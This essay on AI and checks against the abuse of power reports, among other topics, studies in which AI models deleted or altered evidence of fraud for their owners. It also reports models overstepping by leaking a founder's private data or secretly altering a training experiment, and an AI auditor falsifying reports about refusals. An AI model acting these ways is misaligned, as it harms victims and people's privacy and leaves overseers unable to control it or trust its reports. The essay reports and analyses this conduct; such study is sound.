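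Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that tells its Claude models to behave like "a conscientious objector" when someone tries to use power illegitimately. An article in Lawfare objects to the name because a real constitution limits a ruler to protect the ruled, while Anthropic wrote this one mainly for Claude to read. The company can also rewrite it. Published rules still let outsiders compare what a model does with what its developer promised.

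### How models behave when they meet wrongdoing

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, January 2026) gave 16 AI models the job of monitoring messages at an invented bank and told each one to obey the chief executive and protect profits. In the scenario, an employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to meet the chief executive in the basement, and then writes that he is trapped and bleeding. The chief executive tells the AI that he has dealt with him "permanently" and asks it to delete the employee's messages.

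The models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. Twelve of the 16 models did so in at least half of their runs, and four never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a less dramatic case. A founder who is closing a company has paid himself $35,000 and wants the AI on his laptop to tidy the records before investors look at them. In 119 of 260 runs across 13 models, the AI altered records that could have served as evidence. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The five researchers, two of whom work for Anthropic, warn against ranking models by these results because they searched for situations in which particular models failed.

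Some developers can evidently build models that usually refuse. But the differences between models may matter more than the average refusal rate, because an owner can choose among them. If one capable model will alter the accounts, the refusals of ten others don't help much. A ruler who wanted an obliging tax commissioner had to interview people and might misjudge them, as Nixon did with Walters, but one who wants obliging software can run the same test on every model in an afternoon.

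Models also overstepped. In some runs of the laptop case, GPT-5.5 sent the founder's private information to a lawyer and warned investors while he was away. In another scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent for a team at an AI company and objected to a training experiment the team was planning. In 11 of 20 runs, it secretly changed the experiment and presented it as normal. Gemini's secret interference is much closer to Gary Cohn taking the letter off Trump's desk than to Walters openly refusing Dean.

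Lynch and his colleagues also found a problem with using AI to check other AI. They showed models records of an AI refusing an instruction, such as one to maintain a system for watching citizens, and asked only whether it had followed the instruction. When told that a truthful answer would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview answered falsely 86 per cent of the time. When a truthful answer would instead protect refusals, the figure fell to 17 per cent. Many people would sympathise with the motive, but nobody can rely on an auditor that falsifies reports, even for a good cause. Letting the model decline to answer cut its false answers to 4 per cent, so part of the remedy may be to give AI an honest way to object.

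### AI that reports people

An AI system that reported wrongdoing could make up for the loss of human witnesses. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI agents inside companies will often have the evidence, because they can read files, messages and the logs of other systems. Software that does the bookkeeping, for example, has access to any false entries.

Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh* describes a 2025 test in which Claude 4 worked for a simulated drug company and found signs of fraud in its safety data. Claude wrote to the Food and Drug Administration and copied in the SEC and the news organisation ProPublica. Its instructions told it to "act boldly in service of your values", so this was not its ordinary behaviour. Lynch and colleagues tested models in a scenario where an AI company published a misleading safety result, and the models sent confidential information outside the company in only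 9 of 260 runs. OpenAI's rules forbid a model to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", giving whistleblowing as an example.

One good reason for such a rule is that AI systems make mistakes. Suppose an AI system handles 10 million work sessions a day, and one in 10,000 involves a serious crime. If it detects 90 per cent of the crimes and wrongly accuses someone in one innocent session in 1,000, it will send 900 correct reports a day and about 10,000 false ones. Investigators would soon stop reading the reports. A human accountant also makes mistakes, but usually knows the people involved, can ask questions for weeks, and could lose their career for being wrong.

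Software that reports crimes to the authorities would also be politically dangerous at scale. It would be present in every conversation, and in a country where dissent is a crime, it would report dissidents. Holding anyone responsible for a false accusation would be hard, since the developer would not have made the accusation and the employer would not have wanted it made.

A narrower version seems more promising. The legal scholars writing in Lawfare ask whether government AI could report automatically to Congress in appropriate cases. A person there could check each report before acting on it, and a false alarm would do less harm than one sent to a newspaper. But this channel depends on who receives the reports, and President Trump dismissed the inspectors general who would have been obvious recipients.

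### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If the model will not refuse, the company that supplies it might. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic kept its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, though it had loosened its other terms for national security customers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new wording, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

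The government cancelled the contract. President Trump and Hegseth also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company had to fight in two courts (Anthropic, 2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one label in March and ruled for the company in August, calling the government's record of its reasons "slim". In Washington, an appeals court refused in April to suspend the other label, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases during a conflict (quoted in MeriTalk).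 Days after the August ruling, a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

In September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's label on Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the court's judges to reconsider, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks they probably will, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

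Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that if the government disliked the model, it could simply not buy it (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). A government that stops buying loses a good product, and that loss gives a supplier some power to restrain it by refusing. But if the government can also damage the supplier's other business, the next company has much more to lose by refusing. Nixon would have had a similar power over Walters if he could have dismissed him and then forbidden every firm with a federal contract to hire him.

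In some ways an AI company is a stronger check than a profession. It can withdraw its models from every office at once and afford years of litigation, and the president cannot dismiss its chief executive. But no licensing body will punish a company that gives in. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI much as it had turned to psychologists when doctors would not help with interrogations.

Terms of use are also much cruder than a professional's judgement. They prohibit categories of use, and a supplier may never learn about a breach. An order to audit several hundred of the president's opponents would have broken neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions. Walters saw what was wrong with the order because he had the list. And if all the leading suppliers agreed on strict limits, a few executives would have a veto over elected governments, and their investors would stand to gain or lose money from how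 they used that veto.

### Outsiders with inside access

AI companies need checking too. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluation group, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

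Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners have much more power, because they work for the state and a bank cannot ask them to leave, but they can still miss things. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises big American banks, admitted in 2017 that it had known in 2010 of some 700 complaints about sales practices at Wells Fargo and had not followed them up properly. The bank's staff kept opening accounts that customers had not asked for.

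Assessors could look for signs that a model has the singular loyalty that Forethought fears, a job ordinary staff have never had to do. A ministry's lawyers cannot detect that loyalty by using the model. But assessors work at the developer, so they will not see a minister tell a benefits office to reject claims from one district. They also cannot stop a company that ignores their findings. Their main contribution may be to show whether a developer's promises about what its model will refuse to do are true.

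### Laws that require a person

A law that requires a human signature keeps at least one person in a position to refuse. European Union data law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made by software alone. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that this right applies to a German credit agency's scores when lenders rely on them so heavily that the score effectively decides the loan. Since 2025 a California law has barred health insurers from letting AI alone refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision.

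The signature that such laws require can be nearly meaningless. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At 1.2 seconds each, one doctor could reject 300,000 claims in about 100 hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take 50,000 hours, or roughly 150 doctors working full time for the two months.

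A legislature that wanted a real check would therefore have to regulate how the work is done as well as require a person to sign. It could limit how many decisions one person may sign in a day, give that person the whole file, and protect them from dismissal for refusing. All of this costs money, so employers will press for exceptions, and Utah's prescription trials suggest that they will often have a reasonable case. The law is also a less reliable check on a government than on a company, because a government may be able to change it.

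### Courts and legislatures with their own AI

The Lawfare article predicts that AI will strengthen the executive more than Congress or the courts, because the executive has more tasks to automate and can act as a single body. It suggests that the other branches may need to adopt AI faster to keep up. It also raises, as open research questions, whether developers could design government AI to obey court orders automatically or send regular updates to congressional committees.

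AI would help most where there are too many records for people to check. An audit office with its own software could compare the benefits office's rejection rates for every district each night and find the effect of the minister's order within days. It could do this without a brave caseworker, but it would still need the data, which the minister controls. If the audit office bought the same model as the ministry, it might also miss the same errors.

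A court's ability to restrain the government depends much more on its judges' powers and independence than on their tools. Judge Lin did not need AI to restrain the Pentagon, because she could make the government produce its reasons and had the authority to reject them. Faster reading would not have changed the minds of the appeals judges who thought the government was entitled to apply its label.

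### Union contracts

Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) points out that screenwriters had welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but that AI threatened the skill studios paid them for.

Under the Writers Guild agreement that ended the strike, nothing AI produces counts as a writer's work, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios must tell writers when material they give them was produced by AI, and they cannot require writers to use AI. The agreement left open whether studios may train AI on scripts. Later that year, actors won a rule that studios need their consent to use digital copies of them. In late 2025, an arbitrator found that the news site Politico had broken its contract with its journalists by introducing AI tools without the notice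 and human oversight it had promised.

These contracts increase workers' power to refuse by making a substitute for them less valuable. Politico's contract is the most relevant to abuses of power, since journalists expose them. But a contract protects jobs, not the willingness to refuse an improper order, and it expires. The writers' agreement ran for three years, so the writers had to bargain over AI again in 2026.

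Union contracts also don't cover many of the people who matter most as a check. American labour law gives managers and supervisors in private companies no protected right to bargain collectively. In March 2025 President Trump ended collective bargaining at many federal agencies, citing national security. Union contracts are therefore a poor check on a president who can cancel them, though they are a reasonable check on a studio.

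### AI that makes experts more valuable

Acemoglu and colleagues would rather change the technology than limit its use. They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first gives instructions so simple that an untrained person can do repairs, which makes the mechanics' training worthless. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults. The third prepares them to maintain spacecraft, work that hardly anyone yet knows how to do. They call only technologies that create new expert tasks, like the third, "unambiguously pro-worker". The second may hurt senior mechanics by helping juniors catch up.

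The choice of tool also affects refusal power. Before AI, the company in the earlier example would have lost $40,000 a year if its staff lawyer left. If a new tool raises their joint output from $200,000 to $300,000 but is useless without a lawyer as good as this one, the lawyer's wage rises to $190,000 and the company's loss if the lawyer leaves rises to $90,000. If the tool also raises the value of a substitute from $20,000 to $80,000, that loss is only $60,000.

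Employers have reasons not to buy such tools. Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that firms may choose automation that lowers total output if it makes well-paid staff easier to replace and so leaves more for shareholders. Employers can also use similar software to help workers or to control them. The paper compares an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work with the app Amazon uses to direct and dismiss delivery drivers, and its authors guess that the technology is not very different.

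They propose nine kinds of policy, including public spending on helpful tools in health and education, taxes that no longer favour machines over staff, and a greater say for workers. Another of the nine would loosen licensing so that nurses with AI can do more of what doctors do. This could well make care cheaper, but it would also weaken doctors' check on employers by giving employers more people to turn to when a doctor refuses.

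One argument for pro-worker AI, made in February 2026, rests partly on the claim that AI is too unreliable to do most expert work alone. AI systems have improved a good deal since then. Even if the argument is right, pro-worker AI would preserve experts' leverage without giving them any new reason to use it against abuses.

### Expertise for everyone else

Much of what professionals know is becoming cheap for the people whom owners and governments might harm. A claimant can ask a chatbot whether a debt notice is lawful and get a draft appeal in minutes. Americans with plans from the government's health insurance marketplaces appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims in 2023, according to the health research group KFF, although insurers reversed 44 per cent of the denials that people appealed. Many of the appeals that nobody made would probably have succeeded.

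Robodebt might have ended sooner in these conditions, because its flaw was simple arithmetic. Still, a claimant needs the nerve to go to court and a court that will hear the case. AI also makes bad claims easier to produce. Judges in several countries have caught lawyers and people representing themselves citing nonexistent cases generated by AI, and an office swamped with machine-written appeals may automate its replies.

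AI is most useful to journalists once they have the documents. The Panama Papers, a leak from a law firm that helped clients set up offshore companies, contained 11.5 million files, and more than 370 journalists spent about a year on them. AI could now do much of that reading in days, but journalists would still need someone to leak the files. Easy access to expertise makes each leak more dangerous to the wrongdoer, which partly compensates for having fewer insiders, as long as some remain.

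This check is the hardest for a ruler to switch off, because millions of people have it and many models run on private computers. But readers and claimants usually learn of an abuse only after it has happened, whereas Walters refused before any audit had begun.

### Professionals with nowhere to go

Peter Turchin, who studies why societies break down, thinks that professionals could become most dangerous to the existing order after they lose their jobs. He starts with the example of horses, which could not resist when engines replaced them. Their number in the United States fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960. Men without degrees have also lost ground since the 1970s, but Turchin argues that discontented masses do not make revolutions without leaders. The leaders come from "counter-elites", educated and ambitious people whom the system has shut out, and AI threatens to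 produce many of them.

Turchin worries most about law graduates. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all lawyers. America had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. Law graduates' starting salaries have split into two groups, with about a quarter of reported salaries near $190,000, about half near $60,000 and almost none in between. If AI removes the worse-paid jobs, Turchin expects it to leave skilled, indebted people with little to lose. He says that in past societies this usually led to revolution, civil war or both.

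The list of revolutionaries is weak evidence, because lawyers are common in every kind of politics, and Turchin adds Lincoln and Gandhi to the list. Testing the theory would require counting the societies that had too many graduates and stayed calm. In a comment on the article, a reader named Peter Mott also objected that America has neither a large bulge of angry young people nor a revolutionary story of a better future. Turchin agreed about the age structure but thought it was not the most important cause. Labour market evidence so far also offers his theory limited support, because firms have mostly stopped hiring beginners and kept their experienced staff. People who never got a first job in law may be as angry as those who lost one, but they have fewer contacts and less practice at organising.

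Fear of such a movement could restrain rulers. A government that expects trouble from unemployed graduates may slow automation, create public jobs or share the gains more widely. It may instead spend the money on police and surveillance, both of which AI makes cheaper. The threat is also imprecise. An official who refuses an unlawful order blocks only that order, while a revolt puts the whole government at risk, including the courts.

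Displaced people may turn against an elected government, as some did in Germany in 1920. The naval brigade that marched into Berlin to support Kapp's coup was about to be disbanded, and its members had training, contacts and a grievance, much like the people Turchin describes. The officials who refused to work for Kapp, by contrast, still had their jobs.

Pakistan's lawyers restrained a ruler. In March 2007 the president, General Pervez Musharraf, suspended the chief justice, and lawyers across the country marched and boycotted the courts. Musharraf resigned in 2008 under pressure from several sides, and the chief justice returned to office for good in March 2009. The lawyers could organise because they were educated and knew one another, as Turchin's theory would predict, but they could disrupt the courts only because the courts still needed lawyers.
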